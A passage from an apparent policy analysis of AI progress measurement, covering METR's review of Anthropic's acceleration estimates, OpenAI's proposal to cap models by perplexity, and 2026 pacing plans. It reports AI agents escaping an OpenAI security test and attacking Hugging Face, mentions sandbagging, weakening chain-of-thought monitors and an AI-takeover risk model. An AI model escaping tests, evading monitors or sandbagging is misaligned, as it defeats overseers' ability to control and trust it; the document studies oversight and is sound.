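| 3 months | 22 points | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 15 points | 0.95 |

In the last row, a laboratory that has nearly doubled its pace appears on the public index to have slowed slightly. The index would look the same whether the laboratory's models were waiting for safety tests or being used for research inside the company. A government checking whether developers were keeping to an agreed pace would therefore need the training dates and scores of unreleased models, which Epoch AI doesn't have.

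### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses far more computing power than it did a year ago, which improves its models. But its training compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if that growth had sped up, and METR says it did not.

Ho and colleagues found that ten times as much training compute adds about 9 ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the industry's largest language-model training runs grows about fivefold a year, which would add about 6 points a year. If Anthropic's compute grew at that rate throughout, and points on the two indices are about the same size, then factors other than larger training runs contributed about 9 points a year before the break and 23 afterwards, or about two and a half times as much.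 This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's real compute figures are not public.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes part of the reasoning. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR doesn't think these can explain why it has lasted a year. Interviews and staff surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR considers its estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the rest of the argument.

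An argument by elimination works only if it considers every plausible alternative, and *nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a strong one. OpenAI accounted for most of the 2024 break in Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic's own trend didn't change until late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning may have doubled each laboratory's rate of improvement once, at different times. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to provide much.

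METR's finding about compute doesn't refute this, since a laboratory can get more from reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute any faster. METR examined internal data on reinforcement learning, but readers can't see what it found. METR also concedes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI's share has grown since. Reinforcement learning may have started the acceleration, and AI assistance may have kept it going.

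A better training method should bend the trend upwards once and leave it straight afterwards, whereas help from AI should keep bending it upwards, because each better model helps more. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further, but a year of scores from a handful of models is too little to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. Until there is more data, nostalgebraist's account is a good reason to treat the 80% as an informed guess.

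Even if the 80% is right, AI has not made research at Anthropic twice as fast as it would otherwise be. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. The research acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up progress, is then 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. It would be 1.2 if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, and 2.1 if it were 3 times. (These figures ignore whatever help AI already gave before October 2025, so they are slightly low.)

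METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It therefore sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. For now, AI cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers told METR of early signs that it soon might.

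### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure than METR. The Indian Express reports that in interviews and informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model said it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because employees answered with little effort and because a gain for an individual is not the same as a gain for the company. The second reason is a matter of arithmetic. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

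1 / (1 − f + f/s).

With s = 12, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast if AI speeds up half of the work, 3.2 times as fast if it speeds up three quarters, and 5.7 times as fast if it speeds up nine tenths. A twelvefold gain on about 55% of the work would double the overall speed. The employees and METR could therefore both be right if nearly half of the work is work that AI doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

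There are also reasons to think the employees overestimate. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR objected to the small sample, the wording, and the coarse answer options, and noted that in earlier research it had struggled to get accurate answers to similar questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

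In a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about Claude Opus 4.6, estimated productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152%. The small sample is a serious problem when answers vary this much, since removing a single answer of 700% would cut the average to about 115%. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a larger survey of 349 technical workers outside the company, which gave more modest results. They put the change in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubts even these lower estimates.

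The trend in these answers is less believable than any single one. The average reported speedup rose from about 2.5 times with Opus 4.6, released in February, to about 12 times in October. If Anthropic's overall pace had risen similarly, its scores would have curved steeply upwards during 2026, but they have followed a fairly straight line since October 2025. Staff surveys are cheap and can show which tasks AI helps with, but they shouldn't determine when a legal duty begins, because employees who knew that high answers would restrict their employer could give lower ones.

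### Counting the work that AI leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which isn't based on how productive people feel. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads.

This index measures how much of the work has passed to AI, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the acceleration has to come from work that people lead with AI's help. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant.

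The share of research that AI leads is more useful as an early warning. People can check an assistant's work as they go, but as AI leads more of the work, checking becomes harder and a shortage of researchers matters less. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the extrapolation starts from a few months of data, and the last part of a job is often the hardest to automate. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. If a new model applies a looser standard for "leading" than the last one did, the index rises even if the research hasn't changed.

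Some other figures METR saw are easier to audit because computers record them automatically. Counts of code and accepted software changes are poor measures of progress, since an AI agent can produce a lot of code that has little value. The computing power a company devotes to its own research agents is a more promising measure, because it would show directly when the company moved chips from customers to internal research. It would not show whether the agents achieved anything, so it should be read alongside scores for the company's best internal models.

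### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any conclusions depended on the redacted material. The redactions left METR's high-level conclusions intact but removed most of the evidence METR considered most important.

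A table in the public version lists what METR saw but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, this includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also redacted the detailed description of the data METR could access, and METR replaced it with the shorter list that Zvi quotes. The redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

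Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is concerned about.

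The second reason is plausible. If a particular way of using research agents doubled Anthropic's pace, describing it could let a rival double its own. This is the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. An aggregate figure partly solves it, because a rival can't learn how to double its progress just from knowing that Anthropic's has doubled. But the reason justifies some redactions better than others. A forecast of the next model's scores would reveal much less about methods than a description of a new algorithm. Readers can't judge whether Anthropic redacted the right amount, and a company with commercial secrets has an incentive to redact too much.

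A reader therefore has to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports a doubling rather than the factor of 1.4 obtained from all developers' models, that AI is the main cause, and that no bottleneck is in sight. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are both very unsure how to combine it. After reading the hidden pages, one expert might conclude that the acceleration is 3 times and another that it is 1.3 times. Zvi goes further than METR when he reads the report as implying that the private case is stronger than the public one.

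Other reviews have involved fewer redactions but also less access. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review but removed nothing. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

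More people could check the evidence without it being made public. Zvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A second inspector with the same access could at least show whether METR's judgement is unusual. McCandlish said the inspection was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embed outside evaluators in the company, but showed why such evaluators are a good idea.

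### The acceleration threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic has attached consequences to a factor of 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for acceleration. Rodriguez describes this threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

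In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

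That criticism is fair, though Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed METR's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further after reading the November report, writing that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

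Whether it has depends on which figure counts.

| Measure of acceleration | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's index, according to the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement, counting only the part due to AI | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's index, with the newest unreleased models | 1.9 |
| A leading indicator from the private August report | 1.97 |
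| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

The third row uses the calculation above, with AI responsible for 80% of the speed-up. The row matters because Rodriguez describes the threshold in terms of acceleration that AI causes. METR's central estimates put Anthropic below the threshold if only that acceleration counts, and at the threshold if all acceleration counts. AECI scores can't be used to decide between these readings, because they don't measure what caused the acceleration.

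How the threshold treats uncertainty matters just as much. METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is close to even. If Anthropic has to take precautions only once it is confident that the ratio exceeds 2, it could wait another year for enough data while its models keep improving. If it has to act once the ratio plausibly exceeds 2, its private report had already met that condition in August. Only the second rule makes sense for an early warning, because a false alarm means doing some security work sooner than necessary, while a missed alarm leaves more powerful models poorly protected.

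Anthropic set the threshold and decides whether it has crossed it. METR can publish its disagreement, as far as the redactions allow, but its view is only advisory. On 5 November McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would release its own analysis of the pace of progress, its position relative to the policy, and new steps on safety and security. KSL reports that Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public later that month. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, it will be telling prospective shareholders that the protections it promised are already due.

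## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

METR's estimate for Anthropic took eleven weeks of access, and much of the evidence behind it is still secret. OpenAI has since proposed a measure that a computer can calculate in minutes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. He wants them to agree on limits and stay within them until the tools for monitoring AI improve. He also published OpenAI's scores since GPT-3.5, though laboratories usually keep such scores private.

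### Scoring a prediction

A base model is what pretraining produces, before any post-training. It reads a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that did come next. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power. Lower is better for both.

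Suppose a line of code ends with three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Then

log-perplexity = (0.105 + 0.693 + 1.609) / 3 ≈ 0.80

and the perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had to choose between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Two thirds of the total comes from the third token, which the model thought unlikely. A better model that gave this token a probability of 0.3 would score 0.67.

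Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. A program can store a likely token in fewer bits than an unlikely one, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it into a smaller file. In his simplified account of AI development, a company builds a large computer and trains a predictor on a huge body of data. The company then uses prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw out abilities that the predictor already has. If that is right, the predictor's score tracks the abilities that all the later stages depend on.

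### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI runs the test on a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The snapshot is "held out", meaning OpenAI keeps it out of the training data. The probabilities in this table are calculated from the scores.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
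|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the full set of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, a developer's log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate.

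The yearly fall is more informative than the ratio because the older slope is so close to zero. The speed-up would be thirteenfold if the older slope had been 0.012 and fivefold if it had been 0.032.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. By contrast, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. Both could be right, since the companies and the measures differ. Perplexity can't show how much AI contributed, because it doesn't record where the ideas came from.

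Pachocki is more worried about the next step. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year. When it switched to the model at 0.76, it began getting answers one after another. He thinks pretraining research could change just as suddenly, as soon as 2027, because simple insights in that field have often gone unnoticed for years. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but not fast enough to keep up.

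The analogy has a weakness, which he partly concedes. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, but a new training method must be tested on scarce chips, and one that works in a small run may fail in a large one. How much AI can speed up pretraining therefore depends on how much the need to run experiments slows that work.

### A limit without a number

Pachocki's post proposes a trigger and a limit. The trigger applies to models between 0.68 and 0.70. Before anyone uses such a model, he wants developers to agree on how to test it, how to attack one another's safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), and what to publish.

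Under the limit, developers would commit not to pass an agreed level, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI found in its own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that these monitors are already becoming less dependable. After reaching the milestone, developers would set the next limit.

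PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that the proposal included no first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

The lack of a specified milestone matters more than the missing number. Suppose developers set the first limit at 0.70 and every laboratory improves by 0.156 a year. A leader at 0.76 reaches the limit in under five months, and a rival at 0.82 gets there about four and a half months later. If the milestone is still some way off by then, the two are level at the frontier and each has an interest in declaring it met, which would be easy if the milestone were vague.

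In one respect, perplexity suits a limit better than most measures, because developers can predict when they will reach the limit and stop before they cross it. They compute the loss, which determines perplexity, throughout pretraining, and scaling laws let them forecast it from smaller runs. An ECI score, by contrast, requires a usable model.

But nobody knows where the limit should be. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a reply that Zvi quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the graph. Pachocki agrees that it wasn't clear in advance. He guesses that the next surprises lie between 0.68 and 0.70, and says he doesn't know what they will be. A limit there would be a reasonable precaution, but no one could derive it from evidence about a particular danger.

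### Nearly three years at the same score

OpenAI's own data provide the most damaging evidence against the metric. Zvi observes that GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, have almost the same log-perplexity. Yet their ECI scores are 125.8 and 153.8, a gap equal to nearly two years of progress at the recent pace, and their time horizons on METR's tasks are four minutes and about six hours. A 2023 agreement limiting models to GPT-4's perplexity would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but hardly affected these gains.

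The perplexity test measures what a base model can predict immediately. Suppose a text contains a hard multiplication problem followed by its answer. A base model might give the right answer a probability of 5%. After post-training, the same model might write out 200 tokens of working first and get the answer right 95% of the time. The test records only the 5%. Pachocki acknowledges that this kind of reasoning drastically increases capabilities without reducing perplexity.

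His defence is that pretraining creates abilities and post-training elicits them. GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train models for it. On this view, perplexity measures a model's potential, which may take years to show. This account is plausible, but it makes a limit harder to set, because the limit would have to leave room for post-training improvements that nobody has invented yet. For GPT-4, that room turned out to be 28 ECI points.

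An average over tokens can also hide the changes that matter. Much of a program consists of brackets, spaces and repeated names. Suppose 1% of the tokens are truly difficult, and a new model raises its probability for each of them from 1% to 50%. This is an enormous improvement, but it lowers log-perplexity by only

0.01 × ln(0.50 / 0.01) ≈ 0.04

which is about three months of progress at the 2026 rate. A model could gain as much by getting slightly better at predicting everything else. A similar complaint came up in the older debate about takeoff speeds, where a comment in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* insisted that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text.

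Then there is the floor. No model can reach zero, because a programmer's choice of a variable name or a comment is partly arbitrary. Scaling laws usually describe the loss as a floor plus a part that shrinks as effective compute C grows:

loss = E + A / C^α

Here E is the floor, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the removable part above the floor shrinks. If α is 0.15, a typical value for language models, and the floor is 0.50, going from 0.80 to 0.70 cuts the removable part from 0.30 to 0.20, which requires about a 15-fold increase in effective compute. If the floor is 0.65, the same drop cuts the removable part from 0.15 to 0.05, which requires about a 1,500-fold increase. OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its code. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so limits spaced 0.05 apart would permit a bigger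 leap each time.

What remains of the case is still worth having. One METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, is unsure that perplexity is exactly right for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and perplexity registers those gains. Nor does it saturate as quickly as a benchmark. And even if post-training did most of the work from 2023 to 2025, pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. A government watching only perplexity would have missed the first period, while one that ignored it might miss the start of the second. (This is an argument for reading it together with scores for finished models, which is presumably what Pachocki means by "other measurements".)

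### Is the bend in the graph real?

According to Zvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

Random error is probably not the main problem. If the loss on single tokens typically varies by about 1.5 around the average, a test of only 10,000 tokens would have a random error of about 0.015. Much of that error also cancels out in comparisons, because every model is tested on the same text.

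A change of tokenizer is a better candidate. The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. Its vocabulary is about twice as large, so each token can hold more text, which makes it harder to predict. It isn't clear that OpenAI corrected for this. If the new tokens are 5% longer, a model that scores 0.91 with them would have scored 0.87 with the old ones. There would then have been an improvement of about 0.04 during the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Including it would reduce the later acceleration from about sevenfold to about fourfold, but a change in 2024 can't produce a bend in 2026.

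The choice of text could skew the comparison between models. Laboratories have worked hard on programming, and a model trained on more code will predict code better even if it has improved little at anything else. If the code snapshot is recent, newer models also benefit from having seen the programming libraries it uses. If an AI wrote part of the snapshot, models related to that AI may predict that part unusually well.

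The best score on Epoch AI's index rose at close to its earlier rate between December 2025 and September 2026, with no sign of a sevenfold speed-up. Gains from pretraining may have replaced gains from post-training that were running out, or the benchmarks may have been too close to saturation to show the pretraining gains. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing the same curve for ordinary prose, using one tokenizer throughout.

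### Comparing laboratories

Each laboratory has its own tokenizer, so scores per token aren't comparable between them. The usual remedy is to divide by the amount of text instead. A byte is a unit of storage that holds one ordinary English letter. If a text has N tokens and B bytes, and the log-perplexity is L, the total loss is N × L. Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it into bits, and dividing by B spreads it over the text:

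bits per byte = (N × L) / (B × ln 2) = L / (b × ln 2)

where b is the average number of bytes per token. Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same file of a million bytes.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Tokens in the file | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.260 |
| Size of the file when compressed | 36,100 bytes | 32,500 bytes |

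Laboratory B has the better model, even though laboratory A has the better score per token. A developer could evade a per-token limit by switching to longer tokens, which a limit in bits per byte would prevent. For example, a model that scores 0.68 per token with four-byte tokens would score 0.85 with five-byte tokens if it predicted the text equally well. It would then comply with a minimum of 0.70 that it had previously violated.

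Bits per byte can't correct for differences in training data. A model trained on a lot of code will do better on OpenAI's test than an equally capable model trained on more biology. OpenAI has a further advantage on its own text, because it has used held-out scores to judge its training methods for years and may have picked methods that happen to suit this codebase. A test for the whole industry would need many kinds of text, and developers would have to agree how much each kind counts, as they would with the benchmarks in an index.

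Microsoft has already used OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, to compare one of its models with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model scores 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. In the statement that Zvi reproduces, Suleyman called Microsoft's access a special case and said that comparisons across the industry might need bits per byte and other test sets.

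Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has a licence to its models until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Exame also reports that Microsoft trained a model called MAI-Base-2, apparently the same one, on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. If each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, the training used roughly 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the American threshold. If that estimate is right, a rule with that threshold would not cover a model whose perplexity is close to that of a recent frontier model.

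The comparison also shows the metric's main weakness. In October, Microsoft's model was still in post-training, while Sol was a finished product whose time horizon METR could not measure precisely. A regulator could infer something from their similar perplexity about the capabilities Microsoft might soon have, but little about its current ones.

### Whether an auditor could run the test

An outside auditor could run the test quickly. Scoring a million tokens on a model like Microsoft's, which uses 80 billion of its parameters for each token, takes about 1.6 × 10^17 operations. A single H100 could do that many in about seven minutes, although in practice the model would need many chips to hold it. METR takes far longer to estimate a time horizon. The auditor also wouldn't need to take a copy of the model, since the test requires only the probability the model gives to each token.

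The test text is a harder problem, because a developer that has trained on it, or on something very similar, will get a score that overstates its model's ability. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI guards against this by testing on its main code repository, which it excludes from training. But rivals can hardly rely on a secret test that belongs to a competitor, and OpenAI is unlikely to give all of them its internal code.

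An independent body could collect text that no developer has seen, such as private code and unpublished documents, and replace it every few months. Each replacement would shift perplexity scores, because some text is easier to predict. The body could correct for this by running the same few open-weight models on each set of text as reference points.

A limit would give developers a reason to seek worse perplexity scores. They could, for example, leave text similar to the test's out of the training data, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and continue it under another name. Pachocki notes that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the phases of training. A rule would therefore have to cover every stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, whatever the developer calls it.

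Crude tampering would also work if the developer ran the scoring software. A program that cut every reported probability by a tenth would raise log-perplexity by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.68 would then appear to score 0.785, which would hide eight months of progress at the recent rate. To prevent this, the auditor would have to run the scoring software and check that each set of probabilities adds up to one.

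None of this proves that the model under test is the developer's best. To establish that, an auditor would need training records, and so the kind of access METR had at Anthropic. Perplexity does make those records easier to check. If a run used several times as much compute as the last one and its declared loss is no better, the auditor should ask why. Sandbagging by the model itself is probably a smaller worry here than in tests of agents, because a base model is only predicting ordinary text and is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

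### Who else will publish

METR's staff mostly welcomed the disclosure. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit in many systems for pacing AI, and hoped other companies would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said this was more than Anthropic had shared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and linked it to the standards that laboratories promised to develop under September's White House accord.

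Zvi considers the metric useful despite its faults, and wants every frontier lab to publish its scores. He argues that the scores needn't be comparable between labs at first, because the most informative part is how they change across one company's models. This seems right for shared awareness, since a government could see that a lab's loss had begun to fall faster without knowing how it compared with anyone else's. But a common limit would need comparable scores from the start.

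According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind point out that a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. A model that predicts human writing well will also predict the mistakes people commonly make. Zvi questions whether lower perplexity caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, since nearly everything about these models improved at the same time. OpenAI could test this by giving the same post-training to base models with different scores and comparing the results.

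Publication also lets competitors see where OpenAI stands, a drawback that Pachocki accepts. Rivals can also see from the graph that pretraining is producing gains again after seeming to stall for almost three years, and some may respond by spending more on it.

Anthropic has published no equivalent. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic contains the company's perplexity scores, though he has no inside information. According to Zvi, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but it hasn't named a specific measure to use instead.

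Publishing its scores may also expose Anthropic to legal risk. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Zvi reports that the quiet period, when a newly listed company has to be careful about what it says in public, lasts until 14 December. He also mentions Section 11 of the US Securities Act, which lets investors sue over false or missing information in the document that registers a company's shares. If Anthropic published its scores now, investors could ask why that document left the scores out, and challenge each choice behind the numbers. Zvi doesn't know how serious this risk is. Microsoft is also a listed company, but it had no recent prospectus that investors could challenge in this way.

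Anthropic has discussed its training plans despite the quiet period. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on pacing, which Tech Trenches reviewed critically in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic will postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and the essay's other delays are also measured in days and weeks. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't confirm that it changed. A published loss curve wouldn't prove that the schedule changed either, but it would show whether Anthropic's base models stopped improving for a while.

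## The 2026 pacing proposals and who would collect the figures

OpenAI's perplexity proposal specifies a metric but no limit. Most of the other 2026 plans for pacing AI (deliberately limiting how fast frontier capability grows) specify neither. These plans also depend on someone collecting figures from developers, and very few of the bodies that might do so can currently compel developers to provide them.

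### Which plans name a measure

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by more than 1,300 people. It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI research. The letter contains no metric or value. That is reasonable in a request to build the tools, but the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, complains that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies.

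The institute's own version starts by identifying which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks. It leaves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, to set thresholds. If a developer crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into selling existing AI or into research that makes further automation safer.

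On 3 September, five sponsors of state AI laws in New York, Illinois and California published a shorter appeal, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They urged the laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The laboratories would work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken their race for capability. Demonstrating this would require a measure of safety, a measure of capability and a way to compare them, but the legislators proposed neither measure.

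Nine days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". One of his reasons was an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI security test and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

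Amodei left open what the second step would limit. The law firm Holland & Knight lists training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI as possible limits. It also describes possible checkpoints, where a model with a certain ability would have to pass safety tests before its developer continued. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build its successor.

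By then, only one group had published a full set of values. About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four options for the US government. The group, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded, called its ideas tentative.

| Plan | What to measure | Who measures | Value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Blank | Blank | Blank | The government prepares tools |
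| AI Futures Project | Use of computing power, age of models, or risk | Auditors inside companies | 70% and 25%, nine months, or 1% a month | Less or slower capability research |
| Institute for Progress | Risks from automated research | Blank, with CAISI writing guidelines | Blank | Chips and staff move to other work |
| State legislators | Blank | Third parties | Blank | Joint restraint until safety catches up |
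| Amodei, September | Several candidates | Embedded evaluators | Blank | Safety work before further progress |
| Amodei, November | Time since training, and capability relative to safeguards | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | 60 to 90 days, but blank for capability | A wait, or a ban on training or use |

### The plan with numbers

The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would make companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The pause would need little preparation, but companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

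Under the second option, companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research, and would have to publish almost all the code and results of that research. Auditors would not need to judge whether a project is really about safety, because a company that used the safety share to improve capability would pay for all of the work and share the benefits with its rivals. But researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods for fear of revealing them, so the AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%.

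The full version leaves 5% for capability research, and the group assumes that the published safety work advances capability as much as another 5% would. A company that had been using 60% of its chips for capability research would therefore drop to an effective 10%, a sixfold cut. If its total computing power grew 2.5 times a year, its effective computing power for capability research would return to the old level in about two years.

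Officials would therefore have to adjust the percentages, and the AI Futures Project suggests doing this with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), preferably including some secret benchmarks. The index wouldn't need to be as accurate for this as for setting a limit, because a three-point error might make the required share slightly too high or too low but wouldn't shut down a company that had complied. Checking the shares is harder than adjusting them, as METR's cancelled check at Anthropic showed.

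The fourth option is a limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A panel of outside assessors would estimate the risk. In the AI Futures Project's example, a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and regulation cuts this to about 40%. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk, their combined risk would reach 40% in 17 months. If regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.6% to keep the combined risk at 40%.

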